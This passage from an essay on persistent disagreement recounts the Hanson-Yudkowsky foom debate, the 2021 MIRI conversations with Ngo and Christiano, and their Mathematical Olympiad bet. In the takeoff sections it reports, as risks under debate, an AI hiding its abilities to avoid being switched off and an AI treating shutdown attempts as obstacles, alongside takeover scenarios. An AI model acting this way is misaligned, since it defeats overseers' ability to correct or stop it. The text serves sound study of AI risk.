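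The equal weight view implies that people should move towards the middle only if they regard each other as peers. If Elga is right about disputes that cover many linked questions, opinions should converge within each camp but hardly at all between the two camps. On Kelly's view, those who misread the evidence should move further than those who read it correctly, though an observer may not be able to check whether they did until the outcome is known.

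Fogelin's account fits best if researchers change their minds as if converting, joining a new group of colleagues and revising a dozen linked opinions at once. Lugg would expect them to agree on smaller points first and on the large one later, if at all. Because of the Duhem-Quine problem, a researcher whose forecast fails can easily change the date or the mechanism and keep the conclusion. The Neptune test applies here too, which means checking whether the revised forecast makes any new claim that could turn out false.

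If superintelligence is like Chalmers's big questions, even a very good debate will only shorten the list of premises that two camps dispute. That can still be useful, because two people who trace most of their 208-fold difference to a single premise know what to investigate next, provided that premise can be investigated before a superintelligence exists.

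## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden intelligence explosion, 2008 to the present

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent about a month arguing over whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself until it overpowered everyone else. They argued in posts and comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared about avoiding common mistakes in reasoning. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book contains more than 50 posts and, with later additions, runs to over 700 pages.

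Hanson and Yudkowsky were unusually well prepared to resolve a disagreement. They respected each other, had no time limit, and knew Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement. Hanson had been writing about disagreement for years, and Cowen and Hanson (2004) thank Yudkowsky, among others, for his help with *Are Disagreements Honest?*. Hanson and Yudkowsky still failed to agree, which Yudkowsky later described to a live audience as "really quite embarrassing".

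### A fast and local takeoff

Yudkowsky's claim, which both men called "foom", was that at some point an AI would make a fast, local leap in capability. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" to mean that one system would make the leap while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. He noted that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

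Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much else. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risks would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson even expected the world economy to double every week to month after the next great transition. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%, which would make their odds differ by a factor of at least 11.

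Hanson and Yudkowsky never quite settled what "fast" meant. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument worked as well for a leap lasting two years as for one lasting a week. In 2011 and 2013 Hanson was still arguing against a scenario in which an AI took over the world in a few weeks or a weekend. The difference matters because other developers and governments could do much more in two years than in a few weeks.

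### Yudkowsky's case: improving the improver

Yudkowsky starts from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that can find rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Natural selection does this with animals, and engineers do it with cars. He argues that for almost all of history the products of optimisation improved while the processes hardly changed. For example, cats didn't change how natural selection works, and science didn't rewire the brains of the people who invented it. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern through recursive self-improvement.

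He compares this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $30 after three years if she spends each payment, but her income grows exponentially if she buys more bonds with it. He then applies the idea to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. Suppose that computing power y grows as e^t while humans do the research. If the researchers themselves run on the computers, their speed depends on y, and Yudkowsky suggests replacing the time t with y:

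dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

The constant C depends on the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. If y starts at zero, it takes 0.63 units of time to reach 1, another 0.23 to reach 2 and another 0.09 to reach 3. Yudkowsky didn't expect real computers to follow this curve to infinity, and he doubted that any equation could predict the course of a self-improving AI. His conclusion was only qualitative: growth should speed up sharply once its output feeds back into it.

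The argument fails if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that this is not the case. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same architecture, yet humans can build a technological civilisation and chimpanzees cannot. Evolution also did not take ten times as long over its latest step towards humans as over the one before. He infers that better minds did not become harder to find on the way to human level, and he sees no reason why the difficulty should begin exactly there, since neurons are slow and people make many mistakes.

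Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay local because AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned. He thought that even if two copies of the same program saw the same apple, neither could read the concept the other formed. He therefore expected an AI that improved itself to keep the improvement, and any later gains built on it, to itself.

### Hanson's case: many small innovations

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan could work. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.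 A few years later the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argued from the history of growth. Foom would be a sudden, lasting rise in the world's growth rate, and Hanson counts three earlier ones, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory, and half from their neighbours copying them. The first industrial regions gained a great deal but still needed trading partners. The gains spread more widely with each transition, and Hanson expects this trend to continue, though he calls the three cases only a weak guide.

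Both arguments rest on a view of what intelligence is. Hanson compares a mind to New York, which works well because of countless details that nobody fully understands. No theory of cities would let someone design a vastly better one all at once, and he doubts a theory of minds would either. He thinks an AI's ability will depend mostly on its "content", the many separate skills and facts it has acquired, and much less on its architecture, the basic design that holds them together.

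Hanson calculated that if an AI found 20 deep insights in a row, each doubling its power, it would become about a million times more powerful. That is six orders of magnitude, and he estimated that a foom that took over the world would require more than 20. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of ordinary development first, then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. On Yudkowsky's figures, Hanson's 20 insights would be enough for the dangerous step, the one to advanced nanotechnology.

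The two men also drew opposite conclusions from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson attributes human dominance to language and culture, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries. He thinks culture gives little benefit until a species has enough of it, so a small difference between species could have produced an enormous difference in results without any great improvement in the brain.

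### When can an abstraction be trusted?

Early in the debate, Hanson traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the abstractions they each used. Abstracting means ignoring some details to focus on others. For example, how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its weight and volume, while the danger of holding it up in a thunderstorm depends on its length and whether it conducts electricity. Hanson took his abstractions from the study of economic growth, while Yudkowsky had developed many of his own. Nobody had tested either set on an AI that redesigns itself, because no such AI existed.

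Hanson's rule was to "test near, apply far". New theories are easy to invent, so people should first test them where there is plenty of data, then apply the successful ones where there is little. Economists had spent decades comparing their growth models with evidence, but Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation had not been tested in any similar way.

Yudkowsky objected that history usually fits more than one abstraction. Moore's law could describe how computing power grows with time, with investment or with the amount of thinking engineers do. All three versions fit the past about equally well, but they give very different forecasts if engineers start thinking a million times faster. He also asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that the earlier evidence might not have been enough to predict it.

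The sharpest exchange was about whether Hanson followed his own rule. He had modelled an economy with machine workers, in which labour became cheaper. Yudkowsky complained that no worker in it ever thought faster than a human, and asked why the model counted as tested when his own equation did not. Hanson answered that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently, one of the few points either man conceded.

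Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed finding a referee. Hanson proposed Garrett Jones, a colleague who studied intelligence and growth and who had already read and liked Hanson's model. Yudkowsky was interested, but he said he wouldn't necessarily trust growth economists, since all their experience was with humans. So the two disagreed about who was qualified to judge their disagreement as well as about superintelligence itself. Disagreement of this kind is a mark of what Fogelin called deep disagreement.

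Hanson's rule is good protection against theories that people fit to the facts afterwards, but it doesn't determine which tested theory applies to a new case, which was the point in dispute. To group self-improving AI with farming and industry, Hanson first had to judge that they were alike in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer one comparison with another. But his alternative, reasoning directly about causes, gave a sceptic very little to check.

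Hanson's confidence that foom wouldn't happen must have come mainly from his view of minds as collections of many small parts, rather than from historical trends. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern of past transitions failed to continue, Hanson gave that failure a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2. If foom would break the pattern and Hanson put its probability below 1%, then he must have given it less than a 4% chance even if the pattern broke, which the trends can't explain.

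The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), thought the whole subject depended on people's fallback positions. Yudkowsky's was that this time is different, while Caplan's was that he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would emerge gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

### How each explained the failure to agree

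Some of the trouble was ordinary misunderstanding. Hanson at first used "unfriendly" to describe an AI that dominated its competitors, while Yudkowsky used it for an AI with bad values, however powerful. Hanson reworded his post as soon as Yudkowsky pointed this out. Each also summarised the other's position in ways the other didn't recognise.

In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected the hard part to be finding out why each of them believed what he did. He had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out why he thought AI depended on a few large insights, and he didn't see how Hanson could have worked that out for him. His best guess was that Hanson imagined future minds as "little black boxes" that were cheaper than people but otherwise much like them. Yudkowsky wanted to open the box and ask what would happen if someone enlarged the mind inside,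 redesigned it or simply ran it faster. He suspected that Hanson's complaint about untested abstractions was not his real reason for rejecting this line of argument.

Two days later, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky turned to Aumann's theorem and argued that the problem was trust. In a version of his example, a fair coin has already landed. Ann has evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1, and Bob has independent evidence that favours tails by 6 to 1. Combined, these give odds of 4 to 6 for heads, or a 40% chance. But Bob thinks Ann overrates her evidence, so he counts it as only 2 to 1 and arrives at 25%. If Ann thinks his discount is unfair, she will stay at 40%, and they can keep disagreeing even though each knows exactly what the other believes.

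To settle this, they would have to agree on how rational each of them is. At that point, Yudkowsky wrote, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". He admitted that the excuses he could make, such as that the other person is biased or hasn't understood, are also the ones creationists use against scientists. Hanson added that if you believe your opponent would persist only with a clear reason of this kind, you should take his persistence as a sign that he has one and back down.

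Hanson's own explanation was simpler. In "Wrapping Up" he pointed out that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and asked what Yudkowsky knew that they didn't and why he couldn't tell them. Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", he concluded that "there's just not much there". He accepted that the human brain might have many flaws, but argued that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach someone how to build a better car.

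Hanson was looking for missing evidence, while Yudkowsky thought the difficulty lay in intuitions that were hard to put into words. Both explanations could be partly right. The two men mostly exchanged arguments and did not try to resolve the disagreement by taking turns announcing and revising their credences. Hanson supplied both of the probabilities with which the debate began.

### The audience moves and the speakers don't

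In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson argued against it.

| | For (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 | 85 |
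| After | 32 | 33 | 65 |

Hanson had gained ground and won by one vote, but he said this probably revealed little about him, since people with contrarian views usually win such debates. The larger change was that 20 fewer people voted. The moderator reported many more undecided people than before, and Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided. One reader in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, an online discussion of the event, suggested that many of them had never heard the other side's arguments. That is plausible, but some may have left or not bothered to vote, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how many people switched sides.

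The debate clarified the disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to reach human-level AI, and he compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a definite function. Hanson again compared it to New York, whose quality lies in thousands of little things. Neither speaker said his view had changed.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It surpassed earlier programs without studying any human games. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky each then wrote about it.

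Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo Zero strong support for his view. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program did better without it. He argued that if accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains in AI, it had failed to do so in Go. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system with fixed rules, and challenged Hanson's side to state exactly what an AI could not learn quickly in a more open environment.

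Hanson thought the result was very weak evidence. He had always accepted that a narrow tool could make fast progress without much content, and a program that only plays Go is a narrow tool. His claim was about systems with abilities as broad as a person's.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero's success would have been surprising if Hanson were right, and Hanson disagreed. Hanson's reply was consistent with his earlier argument, which had depended on the breadth of intelligence since 2008. But the exchange would have been more useful if they had agreed beforehand how broad a program had to be for its success to count against him.

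Later systems complicated both readings. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, needed human games to get started. Large language models, which have much broader abilities, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Whose predictions were better?

Nobody can yet score the forecast of foom, but the debate included many smaller claims about how AI would develop. In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tried to score these by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years after the debate. This is an informal way of estimating a likelihood ratio. The table states each claim so that Yudkowsky would agree with it and Hanson would not.

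| Claim | Better prediction | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Language models far surpassed it without its facts |
| AI will arrive before anyone can run a copy of a human brain on a computer | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI advanced much faster |
| AI systems will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers reuse and combine trained networks |
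| Improvements to one AI will not help others much | Hanson | Most developers adopted the same basic design |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress relied on huge increases in computing power |
| The right architecture makes human knowledge unimportant | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models do not |
| Simple architectures will work across many tasks | Unclear | The prediction came true, but Yudkowsky may not have made it |

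The overall verdict was that Hanson did a little better, and that his advice to rely on tested abstractions had held up well. Computing power is the clearest case. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps even one from 1996. That may still be possible in principle, but anyone who used his estimate to forecast the next decade would have expected progress to come from clever programmers with modest machines.

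Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of the verdicts. Some would have sided with Yudkowsky on exchanging knowledge, because developers mostly train new models from scratch, and combining two models usually works only if they share an early stage of training. Others countered with examples of successful combinations. On computing power, one reader thought today's papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than today's chips. Another later remarked that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still dispute how it turned out after the date has passed.

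The scoring is also lenient toward Hanson on language models, the most important development. He expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, and he called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models are strong evidence against both statements. Hanson was right that human knowledge and computing power would matter, but wrong about how AI would acquire the knowledge. Yudkowsky did no better on language models, since he dismissed the idea of building AI from large neural networks that nobody understood.

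These results make one version of foom less likely, in which a small team in a basement finds the crucial insight and leaves everyone behind. They are weaker evidence against a version in which a large company with vast computing resources does the same. Yudkowsky can adopt the second version without giving up recursive self-improvement, but he should then accept that the change counts somewhat against his original theory.

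Neither man has persuaded the other. In 2014 Hanson responded to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who largely shares Yudkowsky's view, and again took the sceptical side, this time on whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction in the near future. Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

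Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates of doom are hard to compare. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. One reader objected that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at about 30%. Another pointed out that Hanson might count a future in which AIs replace people and settle the stars as a success, while Yudkowsky might count it as doom, in which case part of the gap between their estimates is a moral disagreement.

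### What the debate resolved

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not come to agree on the probability of a sudden intelligence explosion, or "foom", and nothing suggests that their estimates moved closer together. They came much nearer to agreeing on what could happen if many powerful insights about the architecture of minds remained undiscovered. In his summary of the 2011 debate, Hanson described how a team's AI might then use one such insight to find the next faster than all its rivals combined, and continue until it could outcompete the rest of the world. He rejected the premise that many such insights remained, but accepted that something like foom could follow from it.

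Hanson and Yudkowsky's main achievement was finding the crux of their disagreement. Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. Yudkowsky said in his closing remarks that the dispute depended on whether the causes of intelligence come in many small pieces that different groups develop separately. These are nearly the same question, and it is much narrower than the one they started with. But their disagreement over AlphaGo Zero showed that they had not agreed on what evidence would answer it.

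Hanson and Yudkowsky made almost no near-term predictions that both would have recognised as a test, so others had to search hundreds of pages for them years later. Yudkowsky came closer in 2021, when he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued and looked for something to bet on.

They agreed that the risk deserved attention but disagreed about what to do. Hanson said he was glad somebody was working on it and called Yudkowsky a good candidate. He wanted to manage AI mainly through property rights, and through insurance that would make developers pay for any harm. Yudkowsky thought these measures would fail against a system that could overpower the courts, and wanted researchers to build an AI with provably stable values before anyone built one without them. Hanson warned that most people who took such a plan seriously would regard it as an act of war.

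## The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, and the Mathematical Olympiad bet

On 5 September 2021 Yudkowsky began a chatroom conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He said that some people didn't think alignment was extremely difficult, and hoped the two of them could fully resolve the matter that day. They were still talking in October. By the end of November eight more people had joined, including Christiano. One reader reported that LessWrong, a forum that republished the logs, showed a word count of 198,846.

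The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set up the chat channels and published the logs almost unedited. The format had some advantages over the blog posts of 2008. Soares moderated, called breaks and suggested cruxes when he thought he saw one. He and Ngo wrote running summaries in a shared document, where the others could object in the margin. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any one argument as his "main" one, because what he argued depended on what the other person already found obvious. After the series ended, participants took questions from readers in a public session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, planned for 2 March 2022.

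### Does a useful AI have to be a dangerous planner?

Yudkowsky told Ngo he expected that once somebody could build a human-level AI that was easy to scale up, only a few developers would have one for the first three months to two years. After that, so many would have one that somebody would scale theirs up and destroy the world. He concluded that one of the early developers had to use its AI to stop all the others before then, which he called a "pivotal act". His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used the example only to show how drastic a pivotal act would have to be.

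He then asked what kind of AI could do such a thing. It would have to search possible courses of action for one that leads to the desired outcome, foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them. Soares compared this to a laser that must keep refocusing and redirecting its beam to hit a distant target through fog and past mirrors. In this comparison, people's attempts to switch the AI off or change its aim are more fog and mirrors. People would need a planner that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create, which Yudkowsky thought would be a very unnatural thing to build.

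Ngo accepted that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work by the time one could be built. He thought an AI could understand the world better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. In his view, people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, and an AI trained to answer questions would have no such history. Because evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, he inferred that an AI with Einstein's scientific ability would be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also thought planning ability comes in degrees, so an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours might be brilliant at them but lose track of what it was doing after a week.

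Yudkowsky replied that any system trained to drive red cars very well will be very close to driving blue ones. He thought the abilities to do science and to seize power overlap in a similar way, and that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears and might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. They had identified a bias in each direction but had no way to tell which was larger.

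GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, didn't settle this either. Ngo counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns and that the first human-level AI would probably work differently.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that an AI could plausibly become superhuman at proving theorems without any dangerous planning, and said he would immediately switch to that line of research if a computer-checkable proof could save the world. He worried more about AI doing science, because it would have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. Ngo proposed having AI do alignment research as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great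 detail, two of the abilities he feared most. Ngo called this a crux for him.

By this point Yudkowsky and Ngo were mostly arguing about whether any task is both easy enough for a limited AI and powerful enough to protect the world. Yudkowsky joked that if a rock could do it, he could build a very safe rock. This is a much better question than whether alignment is hard, but Ngo could not name a task that satisfied Yudkowsky. Ngo also expected a less drastic intervention to be enough.

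### The four-year doubling

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how quickly AI would take off, and the blogger Scott Alexander set out their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year. If Christiano is right, the world will see several years of very fast growth before anything more extreme happens, and governments will have time to react. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

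Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, mainly because before anyone can build a very impressive machine, somebody can usually build a slightly less impressive one that is already worth money. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved this way.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the economy might not reveal what was coming even if the technology improved smoothly. First, regulators can keep a useful invention off the market for years, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if the world ended before people could buy self-driving cars. Second, an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

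Yudkowsky also doubted that the technology would improve smoothly. He pointed out that the first nuclear bomb was not a slightly better version of an earlier bomb, and he cited the leap from chimpanzees to humans, as he had against Hanson. Alexander applied the chimpanzee comparison to AI. The evolution from apes to humans took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year.

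Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. But companies try to make AI useful from the start and will make any easy improvement as soon as they can. Alexander illustrated this with a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its revenue would leap when it opened a sales department, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate work on general ability should change the shape of the curve, but he thought it wouldn't necessarily make the curve gentle. Alexander came away convinced that the chimpanzee comparison deserved less weight than Yudkowsky gave it, and I think most readers would agree.

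They had a similar exchange about recursive self-improvement. Christiano argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" could mean a month or an hour. He pointed to nuclear reactions, where tiny changes near a threshold matter enormously. If each neutron in a pile of uranium produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. Alexander thought the analogy fitted poorly. AI tools were already helping programmers a little, so Yudkowsky's argument required a long period in which better tools brought hardly any further benefit, followed by a sudden leap. Alexander saw no particular evidence for this pattern.

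Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about what to measure. The GPT models had continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text, but nobody knew beforehand which score would correspond to writing usable computer code. Yudkowsky therefore thought a smooth trend was almost no help in predicting when an AI could do something dangerous, and expected that people could find smooth trends even as the world ended. Christiano thought this didn't excuse Yudkowsky from making predictions. He offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky chose, and said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose one.

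### One expected future or many

Yudkowsky had trouble conveying the considerations he thought most important. He told Ngo that he hadn't had much luck explaining to anyone what science and seizing power have in common. Later he also declined to list publicly what current systems lacked, because a correct list could help somebody build a dangerous system. In principle he and Ngo could still have reached agreement, since Aumann's theorem requires people to share their credences but not their evidence. But Ngo would have had to trust, without being able to check, that Yudkowsky's confidence came from good evidence.

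Ngo wrote that his and Yudkowsky's "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions" had limited the discussion, as in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, and that further debate would probably run into the same disagreements. He thought it would be more productive for people to learn to think within Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive his conclusions, and then look for new explanations that led to clearer cruxes.

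Much of the discussion that followed was about how to think about the future. Yudkowsky wanted people to describe a "mainline", the detailed course of events they actually expect, and to make claims consistent with it. He told Shah, an AI safety researcher, that every consistent story about the underlying mechanisms is less hopeful than the forecasts people make by freely combining features they would like the future to have. Shah said he didn't understand why that would be true of every consistent story.

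A simple case shows what worried Yudkowsky. Suppose survival requires both slow progress and strong international cooperation, and someone gives each a 50% chance. She treats them as independent and puts survival at 25%. But if governments cooperate only when progress is fast enough to frighten them, the two never occur together and the chance of survival is zero. She would notice this if she tried to describe in detail one world that survives. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared someone in her position to a person who claims to be picturing a number that is both odd and even, and said the way to answer doubts that such a thing is possible is to give an example.

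Christiano replied that he had a broad distribution over possible worlds and gave probabilities because he was uncertain. He thought "mainline" was rarely a useful way to describe such a distribution, and that neat stories which explain everything usually turn out wrong. He did imagine particular futures, but he treated them more as random samples and discarded any in which he noticed an inconsistency.

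Both men have a point, because the two methods guard against different mistakes. Writing out a story in full exposes contradictions but reveals little about how likely the story is. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, has about a 35% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky could accept that, because he based his confidence on regularities rather than a single story. He believed, for example, that ability is connected to dangerous planning in nearly all possible futures. Christiano noticed that this made it hard to make progress in the argument. Whenever somebody described a hopeful world, the two sides disagreed about whether one of its features was plausible, and the answer depended on the regularities in dispute.

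### Who changed their mind

Some opinions did change, mostly on side questions. Yudkowsky had thought that stopping the spread of advanced AI would take international cooperation on the scale of the Second World War, including threats against former allies. Shulman pointed out that the world's most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky said this had changed his mind somewhat, and that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough. Shulman then estimated that if ASML disappeared, the rest of the world could replace it within ten years but not within two, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable. Conversation should work best in cases like this, where one person knows something relevant that the other hasn't considered.

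When Ngo wrote down how much effort governments would need to make, he decided that his original optimism about them was unjustified and that the risk from AI was higher than he had believed. But he found the arguments Yudkowsky had pressed hardest, which were about planning, less convincing than he had expected. If he had reported only a new probability, it would have looked as though those arguments had persuaded him.

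Readers moved towards Yudkowsky as well. After the debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their estimate of the chance of Christiano's four-year doubling by about 4%. The estimate stood at 69% when Alexander wrote, which still favoured Christiano. In an informal survey that placed Christiano's view at 1 and Yudkowsky's at 9, the median answer rose from 5 to 7. The survey is weak evidence about informed opinion, since people who read long arguments about AI are an unusual group and Yudkowsky founded the forum where many of them met.

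### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that talking would not settle the matter and that it would be better to make predictions about the next few years. This proved surprisingly hard because, as Alexander put it, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so their predictions were the same until that moment.

Yudkowsky proposed three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, and expected the third only after people had already faced the danger from AI. On growth, he offered his own prediction, a more than 25% chance that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045.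 But if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect his winnings only when the end of the world looked close, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

In November 2021 they finally found a disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. Yudkowsky had said that he would not be surprised if an AI reached gold-medal standard in 2024. A reader told him that forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher he would go.

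Christiano, who had competed in the Olympiad, at first gave an AI a 4% chance of winning gold by 2025. He then went through ten past contests and imagined how a very good theorem-proving program would do. He judged that gold was unlikely in four of the years, difficult but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. In some years a contestant could get gold by solving only four problems, and an AI would have several attempts. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem of a contest. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem.

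In February 2022 Christiano published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained how the result would change his views. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. He might also raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%.

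Bayes' rule requires his original credence to equal the average of his two possible later credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For takeoff, 8% × 50% + 92% × x = 30%, so he should have lowered his credence from 30% to 28.3% if no AI won gold.

| | Before | If an AI won gold | If none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |
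| Trust in Yudkowsky : Christiano | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1.1 |

The last row comes from the bet. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Somebody who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, and somebody who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky would now trust Christiano only twice as much. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

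Christiano later moved this calculation to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader would have changed the weights by only 5% if Yudkowsky won. Christiano was also uneasy about holding the more unusual opinion, and accepted that people who worked in machine learning might well give a probability above 16%.

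### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's score, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers for the company. Google's systems had scored 28 the year before and had taken longer than the contest allows. The new models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit.

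Before the contest, Christiano had explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, but the developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems and could not submit the best of a hundred attempts. The market stood at 45% shortly before the contest, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and later resolved to "yes". A reader reported that Christiano had confirmed this outcome.

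Yudkowsky won the bet on gold under the terms that Christiano published. Mowshowitz thought the result was not completely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve that problem, which fits the 2025 result, but Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare it with.

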